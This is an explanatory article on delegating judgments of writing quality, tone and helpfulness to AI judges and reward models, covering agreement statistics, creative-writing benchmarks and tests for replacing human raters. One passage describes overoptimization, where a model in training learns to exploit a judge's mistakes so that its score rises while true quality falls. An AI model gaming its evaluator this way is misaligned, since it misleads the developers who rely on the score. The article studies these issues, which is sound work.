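# Delegating judgments of writing quality, tone and helpfulness to AI evaluators

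## What is handed over when an AI judges writing, tone or helpfulness?

An AI judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots, sort training data and train new models, and some teachers and editors now use them to assess people's writing. Anyone can check a verdict on a sum or a computer program by working out the answer or running the code, but the only standard for the warmth of a letter is what people prefer. Anyone who delegates that judgment is therefore using a model as a substitute for human taste.

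The practice got the name "LLM-as-a-judge" from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Chatbots had begun to give long, open-ended answers, and the older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, were of little use on them. Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions (one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A), and gathered about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. They collected another 30,000 votes in a month through their website Chatbot Arena, where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each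 other. Other groups were already trying AI judges, but Zheng and colleagues added a systematic comparison with human raters. Much of their procedure is still used, though the models they tested as judges are long obsolete.

AI judges have spread quickly in research on text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers, and kept the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. AI judges appeared in under 1% of those papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Other things equal, papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely as the rest to report human ratings too, which suggests that AI judges are not simply replacing human ones. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared their AI judge's verdicts with human ones.

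### Three forms of verdict

Take an invented case. Someone asks a chatbot for a short, friendly email to a landlord, asking to move Friday's boiler inspection. Reply A is two lines long: "Hi Tom, could we move Friday's boiler check to next week? Any afternoon suits me." Reply B runs to ninety words, hopes that Tom is well, apologises for the trouble, explains a clash at work and offers Tuesday or Thursday after two. A developer might send both to a judge with an instruction like this one, which follows the pattern that Zheng and colleagues set:

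> Below are a request and two replies. Decide which reply serves the user better, weighing relevance, tone and level of detail. Ignore the replies' order and length. Explain briefly, then answer A, B or tie.

And the judge might return:

> Both replies make the request clearly. Reply B is warmer and proposes exact times, so the landlord can answer at once. Verdict: B.

Plenty of people would rather send reply A. (The instruction to ignore length, a common precaution, also sits awkwardly with a request for a *short* email.)

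In a pairwise comparison, the judge only has to choose between two responses, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 72 models make 2,556 pairs. Benchmark builders avoid this by comparing every model with the same opponent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models over 500 prompts, always against the same older version of GPT-4, so 36,000 comparisons replace nearly 1.3 million.

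In the second form, the judge sees one reply and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10. This costs less, but the number has no natural unit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items out of 5, 10 and 100. Fractions were allowed on every scale, so the scores should have matched after rescaling. They came close for toxicity and sentence similarity. Consistency dropped substantially for summaries and chatbot answers, where quality is a matter of opinion, and it dropped most for the weaker judges. The scale therefore seems to change how a model judges, and a 7 out of 10 in one study may not mean the same as a 70 out of 100 in another.

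The third form uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one or together. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a rubric of 13 criteria for creative writing, which are added to training one at a time. Fit to the prompt comes first and originality last, to keep the model from favoring novelty over coherence. In *Writer-R1* (2026), each prompt has its own rubric, which describes what earns each range of scores, and the writing model receives it before it starts writing.

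A rubric shows the reasons for a verdict, but it doesn't remove taste. Suppose the rubric for the landlord email gives 3 points for asking to move the inspection, 1 for being short and 2 for sounding friendly. Both replies earn the 3 points, only A is short, and the judge gives B full marks for friendliness and A half, so they tie at 5. If brevity were worth 2 points, A would win. The result depends on weights that somebody chose, and scoring friendliness still requires a judgment of tone.

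### Reward models

The judge in the email example is a general-purpose model following instructions, and anyone can change what it values by rewriting the prompt. A reward model gets its values from data. Developers collect pairs of replies in which a rater has marked one as the better, then train a language model to output a single number for each reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, sets out the usual version, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If reply A gets the score *a* and reply B the score *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

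P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring reply to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. During training, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. Training on many thousands of pairs adjusts the scores to best predict the raters' choices.

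A reward model takes little compute to run but gives no reason for its score. A prompted judge gives reasons, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that judges without a structured procedure are prone to "stylistic shortcuts". The distinction between the two is becoming less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes dropping single-number reward models altogether. For tasks that no rule can check, the model under training scores answers against rubrics, and the developers train it to judge as well as to write. They report needing only a small set of human annotations.

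### Where the verdict goes

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the uses of AI verdicts into evaluation, training and dataset construction. A fourth use is giving a person a grade or comment. The same mistake does different amounts of harm in each of these uses.

A ranking averages thousands of verdicts, so if the judge's mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out, and adding prompts reduces the error that remains. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that runs through many verdicts. For example, a judge that favors longer emails moves every wordy model up the list. Still, the harm is limited to a wrong order on a leaderboard, and someone can rerun the comparison with another judge.

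When a judge filters data, it determines which examples a later model will learn from. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a case from software rather than prose, in which a rubric-based judge helped select coding agents' attempts for further training, and the resulting agents did better on test tasks. Wrongly discarding one good example does almost no harm. A consistent bias is worse here than in a ranking, because it can remove a whole style of writing from the data, and nobody reading the finished set will notice that it is missing.

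Using an AI judge in training adds a further risk, because the model learns to do whatever increases the judge's score, including exploiting the judge's mistakes. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. DeepSeek's developers seem to have seen a similar limit in using automated measures for evaluation. They had human annotators compare their model with a rival on 30 office tasks, without knowing which model had written what, on the grounds that automated measures usually miss the nuances of a good open-ended answer.

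Averaging does not protect a person whose writing is judged by an AI. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether their model evaluated other models' output or annotated text from elsewhere, and a student's essay falls into the second category. If a chatbot unfairly loses one comparison, that result is averaged with those from 499 other prompts, but a student may get only one grade. The argument that errors are tolerable because each verdict matters little is therefore weakest when the AI is judging a person's work.

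### Why no outside fact settles it

In all four uses, calling a judgment an error requires a standard, and for taste that standard is other people's judgments, which differ. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that raters weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently, and that these differences are legitimate, unlike those caused by misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong option. Most public preference datasets nonetheless keep only one label for each pair of responses.

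*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often that label hides disagreement among raters, using the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs of replies and four raters for each, raters disagreed about the better reply in 39% of cases, excluding those where every rater had only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, the figure was 24%. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and tagged the causes of disagreement, allowing several for each pair. Length was the most common cause, tagged in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Layout was a cause in 20% and 32%, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and errors in the replies in only 14% and 24%. One pair answered whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better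 gift, once in 356 words and once in 53, and more facts about necklaces probably wouldn't settle which answer is better.

Disagreement among readers limits how often any judge can agree with them. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the two-line email, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. Reward models tend not to reflect this split. Zhang and colleagues found that they favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

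Some parts of "helpfulness" can be checked, while others need judgment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure, though these are easy to separate. If a user asks for a short, friendly email that names Friday and asks for a new date, an evaluator can check for the day and the request but has to judge the friendliness. Whether the email is short is also partly a matter of judgment until the user gives a word limit. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction between hard rules, which a reply must not break, and principles, which it can meet to a degree. But a hard rule can still require judgment. If the rule is "must not sound angry", someone has to read the email and decide whether it does.

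An AI judge can use a reference answer for the part of a response that is checkable. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference. No such answer key exists for the friendliness of an email. The two parts are also easy to confuse in the results. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's view of whether an answer is correct almost coincides with the same rater's view of its overall quality. A judge could therefore match people well on "helpfulness" mainly by spotting mistakes, so its judgment of tone would need a separate test.

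### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its meaning depends on how many verdicts are possible. A rater who guesses at random agrees with another rater 33% of the time when the options are A, B and tie, and 50% when ties are excluded. This is why GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench matched human ones 66% of the time with ties counted and 85% with ties left out.

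Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that two raters would reach without looking at the particular item. Suppose a judge and a human rater compare 100 pairs of emails, each with a longer and a shorter one:

| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Rater picks longer | 70 | 10 |
| Rater picks shorter | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. But each picks the longer email 80% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

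The correction for chance depends on the labels. If the researcher had shuffled each pair and recorded "first" or "second" instead of "longer" or "shorter", both raters would have split about evenly, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is lower with the length labels because the agreement expected from the raters' shared preference for length is then counted as chance rather than as shared taste. Either calculation is valid, but readers need to know which one a study used.

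Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the pooled verdicts were assigned at random. For the emails that is 1 − 0.20/0.32, or about 0.38. With two raters, alpha is usually close to kappa. Its advantage is that it can be used with any number of raters, with missing verdicts and with graded scales, where a gap between 1 and 5 should count for more than one between 4 and 5.

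These figures are low for real preferences. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for the human raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 respectively, using a version of kappa that penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. When Yang and colleagues had language models answer a factual question, whether a given paper used an AI judge, alpha was 0.81. The comparison is rough because the raters and measures differ, but a gap that wide is about what one would expect between a factual question and a question of taste.

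## How often do AI judges agree with human raters?

A judge's agreement rate depends heavily on which texts it compares and whose verdicts count as correct, though people often quote the rate as a fixed property of the model. In pairwise comparisons of creative writing, the headline rates for prompted judges and reward models run from about 53% to 82%, where chance is 50%. The same model has scored 71% on one test and 49% on another.

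### Two tests of creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its human verdicts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a short story and readers upvote the ones they like. Two stories written for the same prompt make a pair, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. Because early posts have longer to collect votes, the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later and led by at least 25%. They also dropped any story with fewer than ten votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always picking the longer one. The researchers then removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, which left 2,480 pairs.

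The researchers showed these pairs to ten general-purpose models, in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers most often, on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70%, and the two smallest open models on 58% and 60%. The researchers then trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, and the best of these reached 78%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests judgments of taste using texts without serious errors. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, covers 51 kinds of writing, from eulogies to science fiction. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven raters, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative, fit to publish). The benchmark includes 1,200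 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts that were similar in length and scored at least one point apart, with two of three raters agreeing on which was better. Fourteen language models prompted to act as judges, including the strongest models of mid-2025, agreed with the human preference on an average of 53.9% of pairs.

Two models appear in both tests. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people on 70% of the Reddit pairs but only 57% of the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on 71% and 49%, respectively.

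### Why the same judge does so much worse

Ying and colleagues suggest that AI judges and reward models mainly detect errors, so they struggle to compare texts that have none. This is probably part of the explanation, but the Reddit stories were not full of errors either. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found grammatical mistakes and incoherence in only some of the losing stories. More often, the losing stories felt dry or were confusing (one science-fiction story had too many characters for its length), while the winners tended to have a twist or a good joke. Such differences are easy to see in amateur writing, but recent language models all produce fairly polished text, and the differences between their texts are likely to be subtler.

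A follow-up experiment by Fein and colleagues fits this account. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 of the prompts, and used their best reward model to pick the top and bottom story for each prompt. A pool of 46 crowd raters compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 raters per pair. The raters chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 73% on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance on the new pairs. Both the raters and the stories were different this time, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the stories.

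On WritingPreferenceBench, twelve of the fourteen AI judges agreed with human raters less often in Chinese than in English. Average agreement was about 52% in Chinese and 55% in English. The Chinese pairs should have been easier to judge, because the raters saw a wider gap in quality between the two texts. The median scores of the preferred and rejected texts were 3 and 1 in Chinese, compared with 3 and 2 in English. Different people rated each language (seven for Chinese, four for English), so the cause could be the language or the tastes of a few raters.

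Genre seems to matter even more. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the raters on 18 of 25 English poetry pairs (72.0%) and 5 of 23 English script pairs (21.7%). With samples this small, a table of 14 judges, eight genres and two languages will contain some extreme results by chance. But 21.7% is also well below the 50% expected from random choice, and a judge that scores that far below it is fairly consistently choosing the text the raters didn't.

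The same thing happened on a larger sample of more than a hundred pairs of Chinese promotional writing, where all fourteen judges agreed with the raters less than half the time and averaged about 38%. On English promotional writing, twelve of the fourteen were above 50%. The judges seem to have shared preferences in Chinese advertising copy that were opposed to the raters'. The overall average of 53.9% therefore combines genres where the judges mostly agreed with the raters and genres where they mostly disagreed, so "barely better than guessing" is not an accurate description of either group.

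Training on human preferences helps, at least when the people behind the training data resemble those behind the test. The reward models that beat every prompted judge on the Reddit pairs had learned from earlier votes on the same forum. In WritingPreferenceBench, four ready-made reward models of the usual single-number kind averaged only 52.7%. (That figure needs some caution, since two of the four have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.)

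Ying and colleagues also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One agreed with the raters on 81.8% of English pairs and 73.3% of Chinese pairs, the best result in either language. The raters' preferences were therefore predictable to a good degree, so noisy labels can't explain all of the prompted judges' failure. But written reasoning doesn't reliably improve agreement. The other two models in the same family scored 57% and 63% in English, and Fein and colleagues found that making a reward model reason before its verdict lowered agreement to 72%.

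### Tone, helpfulness and the grading scale

There is less evidence on tone, and most of it concerns whether judges can recognise a tone, not which tone they prefer. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used an AI judge to label stories as humorous, somber or neutral, and compared its labels with human labels on 100 stories. The judge matched the human label 81.7% of the time, and two people matched each other 84.6% of the time. So a judge can apparently tell a somber story from a funny one about as well as a person can. But a judge and a person could still disagree about whether the story should be somber, just as a judge and a tenant in the landlord example could agree that reply B is the warmer email and disagree about which to send.

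Li and colleagues' study of grading scales comes closest to a recent measurement of how well AI and human scores, rather than choices, agree on general helpfulness. Twelve graduate students and the six AI judges scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The researchers compared the average human score with the average AI score using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the two scores match on every item and falls towards 0 as the mismatches grow relative to the real differences between items.

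Over all the items, the correlation was 0.85 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100. The researchers recommend the shortest scale on this basis. But the choice of scale made much less difference than the choice of task:

| Task, scored 0 to 5 | Human–AI correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 |
| Moral choices | 0.89 |
| Toxicity | 0.86 |
| Summaries | 0.58 |
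| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.52 |

The pooled figure of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence of how well AI judges rate helpfulness. On the chatbot answers, agreement was actually highest on the 0 to 10 scale (0.57) and lowest on the 0 to 100 scale (0.47). With only 25 answers, neither difference is very reliable.

The judges' scores for chatbot answers differed from people's by less than half a point out of 5 on average, even though the correlation was low. Most of the answers were presumably decent, so there was little variation for the judges to track. If people give two good answers 4.0 and 4.3 and the judge gives them 4.3 and 4.0, each score is off by only 0.3, but the order is wrong. Such a judge could weed out terrible answers but would be poor at predicting which of two good answers people prefer, which is the more common task with current models.

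The choice of judge also affected agreement with human raters more than the choice of scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the human average across all tasks, compared with 0.60 for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

### Newer judges and real users

The judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and better models might have closed the gap. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models as judges. On the DSArena website, users upload their own data with a question, two AI agents each produce a full analysis with a report, and the user votes for one without knowing which model made it. The three judges voted on 500 of these comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user on 66.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%.

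These results can't be compared with the 73% from Reddit to measure progress, because they come from data analyses rather than short stories, and which analysis is better depends partly on correctness. They show that newer judges still disagree with the user about a third of the time on open-ended work. When the two reports had different numbers of figures, users chose the one with more in 70% of cases and the judges in 57%. The judges had a stronger preference than users for analyses in which the agent had run more tools and produced more files.

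In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed among themselves that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct one in 68% to 78% of these cases, and users did so in only 41%. It is tempting to conclude that the judges were right and the users were dazzled by charts. But the verdict on correctness was itself the judges' own, and a user who knows the data may have had reasons that no judge could see. (The users may also just have skimmed.)

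Sun and colleagues then used the same 500 comparisons to rank the 12 models four times, once by the users' votes and once by each of the three judges' votes. The rank correlation with the users' list, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Chance must explain some of the mismatch, because each model appears in only about 83 of the comparisons. But if the judges had differed from the users only at random, the differences should have mostly cancelled out over 500 verdicts, and the rankings would probably have been closer.

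The three judges' rates of agreement with human raters were within one percentage point of each other, but their rankings differed noticeably. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns more generally that choosing a judge by accuracy alone can hide each model's peculiarities. In that paper, three of the four judges favoured longer responses and the fourth did not.

### Agreement with one reader and with the majority

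DSArena has one vote for each comparison, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed with the first. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether 67% is mediocre or close to the best possible result.

Suppose that for every pair of texts in a test, 70% of readers prefer text A. Two readers picked at random both choose A 49% of the time (0.7²) and both choose B 9% of the time (0.3²), so they agree on 58% of pairs. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random reader 70% of the time. Its agreement rate is 12 points higher than the rate between two readers because it never picks the minority's choice, not because it has better taste than any of them.

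The same holds for any uneven split. If a share *p* of readers prefers the more popular text, the judge's advantage over a second reader is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*). This is zero only when readers divide evenly or all agree.

| Readers who prefer the more popular text | Two random readers agree | Judge that follows the majority agrees with a random reader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
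| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without always siding with the majority. If readers split 70 to 30 on each pair, two random readers agree 58% of the time, while a judge that sides with the majority on 80% of pairs agrees with a random reader 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Exceeding the agreement rate between people is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and deciding whether a judge can replace a human rater requires a stricter test.

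In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out research ideas proposed by a system they had built. They wanted to use GPT-5.5 to compare the resulting reports because expert raters were too scarce for the number of comparisons. To check the judge, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The researchers concluded that the judge tracks expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

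The experts' 58% agreement matches the figure in the 70/30 example, but the number of experts and pairs allows a more exact comparison. Five experts can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and only four combinations of these splits over ten pairs produce exactly 58% agreement. In those cases, a judge that always sided with the majority would have scored between 72% and 78%. GPT-5.5 scored somewhat lower, at 68%, and matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from 54% to 80%, so it may agree with experts less often than they agree with each other.

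Whether a test uses one reader's opinion or combines many also affects how its scores compare with those from other tests. In the 70/30 example, a judge that always follows the majority would score 70% against single votes, but 100% if the researchers first combined the votes into one verdict for each pair. The Reddit vote totals and the scores in WritingPreferenceBench combine several people's opinions, while DSArena uses single votes. The newer judges' 67% could therefore be closer to the highest achievable score on their test than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% was on its own. Crowd raters favoured the reward model's chosen stories by only 57% to 41%, but if they had split that way on every pair, the reward model would have matched the majority every time.

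Solati Dehkordi and Lampos noticed the same effect in their own labels. Their judge matched the human label for a story's genre slightly more often than two people matched each other (82.7% against 80.6%). They attribute this to comparing the judge with the annotators' combined verdict, which evens out individual differences.

### The average reader and everyone else

The best prompted judges pick up a good part of what a crowd of readers likes, at least when the texts differ as much as amateur short stories do. For polished texts by language models, which are what judges mostly compare in practice, the evidence is weaker, and in some genres judges tend to choose the texts that readers like less. A developer who wants to know how well a judge tracks average taste in, say, marketing emails in Chinese would have to test it on such emails.

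Even a good result would only describe average agreement. Take the 70/30 split again, with 100 readers and a judge that always picks the majority's choice. If the same 70 readers always prefer the brief text and the other 30 always prefer the fuller one, the judge agrees with 70 people on every pair and with 30 on none. If each reader instead sides with the majority on a different 70% of pairs, the judge agrees with every reader 70% of the time. In both cases, the judge's average agreement is 70% and two random readers agree 58% of the time.

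Telling these two cases apart requires many verdicts from each reader, which most of the tests above don't have. Artiles and colleagues' experts gave one verdict each, DSArena's 779 users cast 2,038 votes, or fewer than three each on average, and Reddit publishes vote totals but not how each person voted.

When researchers have looked at individual raters, the average has represented them poorly. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who computed a separate ranking of models for each of 115 people who had voted on a chatbot comparison site. The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04, and for 57% of the voters it was close to zero or negative. Some of this is noise, since one person casts far fewer votes than the crowd. The result also depends on the method, and the average correlation was 0.43 with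 Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Even at 0.43, a judge could match the crowd's ranking and still be a poor guide to what a particular voter likes.

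## How much agreement justifies replacing a human rater?

If readers split 70 to 30 on every pair of emails, an AI judge that matches the majority on 70% of pairs is about as good as another reader. If they split 90 to 10, the same judge is much worse. The level of agreement needed to replace a human rater therefore depends on the task, and researchers first have to measure how often individual people match the majority.

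In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), GPT-4o passed the test for replacing a human rater on a task where it matched the majority label on only 38% of items, but failed on one where it matched 68%. In the task it passed, crowd raters named the relationship between two associated words. They had 16 possible labels, and two raters chose the same one just 33% of the time. In the task it failed, experts compared chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, and two experts agreed 66% of the time.

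### Holding out one rater at a time

In the Alternative Annotator Test, researchers hold out each rater in turn and check whether the judge matches the remaining raters about as well as the held-out person does. For example, three invented raters compare the two replies to the landlord. Ana and Ben prefer the short reply, A, Cara prefers B, and the judge picks A. With Cara held out, the judge matches both remaining raters and Cara matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana held out, the judge and Ana each match Ben but not Cara, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

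Suppose that over 100 such pairs, the judge does at least as well as Cara on 85 and Cara does at least as well as the judge on 80 (both figures include 65 ties). A lead of five points is too small to distinguish from luck. But a judge is much cheaper than a person, so Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the rater's score: 10 percentage points for a crowd rater, 15 for a skilled one and 20 for an expert. Cara is a crowd rater, so the comparison becomes 85% against 70%, and the judge's lead is statistically significant. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters in this way, after a correction for multiple tests.

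Somebody has to decide how far an AI judge can trail a human rater and still pass. The allowance is larger for experts than for crowd raters because experts cost the most.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. That failure is weak evidence against the models, because the sample had only 120 items with about two verdicts each, so holding out one expert usually left only one other to compare against. The results on tone were mixed. Experts had rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten aspects. All six models passed for sensitivity, only one or two passed for each of five others, and none passed for the remaining four. The models tended to fail where the rating took more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

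### Swapping one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test needs raters who have each labelled many of the same items. Preference data often come from a large crowd whose members judge a few items each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a procedure that needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone. It has five steps:

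1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. For each item, draw a panel of *k* human labels (three by default).
3. Copy each panel and replace one randomly chosen label with the judge's.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for the all-human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Take the difference R_m − R_h and add a margin.

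In their experiments, the researchers repeat this 300 times, which produces 300 adjusted gaps. The judge passes if the 5% quantile of these gaps is above zero, meaning that roughly 95% of them are positive. The margin is

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here 1 − R_h is the raters' disagreement, and *c* is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, by default 0.1, or 10%. The fraction k_c / k adjusts for panel size, because replacing one label out of ten changes agreement less than replacing one out of three. Omar and colleagues set *c* using panels of three, so k_c = 3.

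Suppose the human panels agree at 0.40. With k = k_c = 3 and c = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.06. If agreement falls to 0.36 when the judge joins, the gap is −0.04 and the adjusted gap is +0.02. The judge passes only if the 5% quantile of the 300 adjusted gaps is also positive. If their standard deviation is 0.02, the quantile is about −0.01 and the judge fails, but at 0.01 the quantile is just above zero and the judge passes. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many items.

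A panel of two people and an AI judge has three pairs of raters, two of which include the judge. If the judge uses each label as often as the people do, the panel's alpha is the average over the three pairs. A mixed panel at 0.36 therefore combines one human pair at 0.40 with two judge-human pairs at 0.34. To stay within the margin, the judge would need to agree with people at 0.31 or higher. The test is strict when people mostly agree with each other, but it becomes quite lenient on questions of taste, where they agree less. The judge's minimum is 0.885 when people agree at 0.90, and 0.08 when they agree at 0.20.

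Omar and colleagues chose the default by simulating raters and judges that sometimes got a known correct label wrong. With 200 items, judges that made fewer errors than the raters passed 98% of the time, and judges that made more passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better judges passed 88% of the time. On the one real dataset with known answers, a set of labelled photographs, the test's verdict matched how the judge's accuracy compared with people's in 44 of 45 cases. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but no comparable check is possible for judgments such as how friendly an email is.

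### Which judges pass

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every format, so there were 201 pairs of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 pairs (35%) with the default prompt, which tells them to reason before answering, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompting method for each judge. The second figure may be slightly too high, because trying up to five methods gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

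The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. Eleven judges took each text task, and these are the results with each judge's best prompt on seven of the more subjective ones:

| Task | Human agreement | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating in a restaurant review | 0.72 | 11 of 11 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 9 of 11 |
| Quality of a prompt | 0.37 | 8 of 11 |
| Safety of a conversation | 0.20 | 4 of 11 |
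| Severity of abuse | 0.72 | 3 of 11 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.60 | 2 of 11 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0 of 11 |

No judge passed the test for rating the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of a text. Rating persuasiveness is perhaps the closest of these tasks to judging prose. Human panels had an alpha of 0.31 on persuasiveness. Replacing one label with Gemini-3.1 Pro's cut that to 0.06 under the default prompt, though Gemini passed on more datasets than any other model. Part of the drop could come from a judge using the seven-point scale differently from people, since consistently higher scores lower alpha even if the texts are ranked in the same order.

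Results were better on MultiPref, which has four raters for each pair of chatbot replies. Human panels agreed at 0.28, so the margin allows agreement to fall to about 0.21. A panel with Gemini-3.1 Pro reached 0.33 under the default prompt, while one with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.12. A strong judge can apparently replace one of several crowd raters on general helpfulness, though those raters didn't agree much with each other.

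The choice of test also affects the answer. Omar and colleagues ran the AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test on the nine datasets that suit the older test, and the verdicts matched in 68 of 94 cases. Where they differed, nobody can say which test was right without correct labels. On irony, nine judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test, while on conversational safety, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test.

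### A pass for the whole pool

Passing the test means little when raters barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that labelled at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences about generated output fall below that, including those on images (0.12), video (0.04) and synthetic speech (0.01). The test also can't detect errors the judge shares with the raters, such as overrating long emails.

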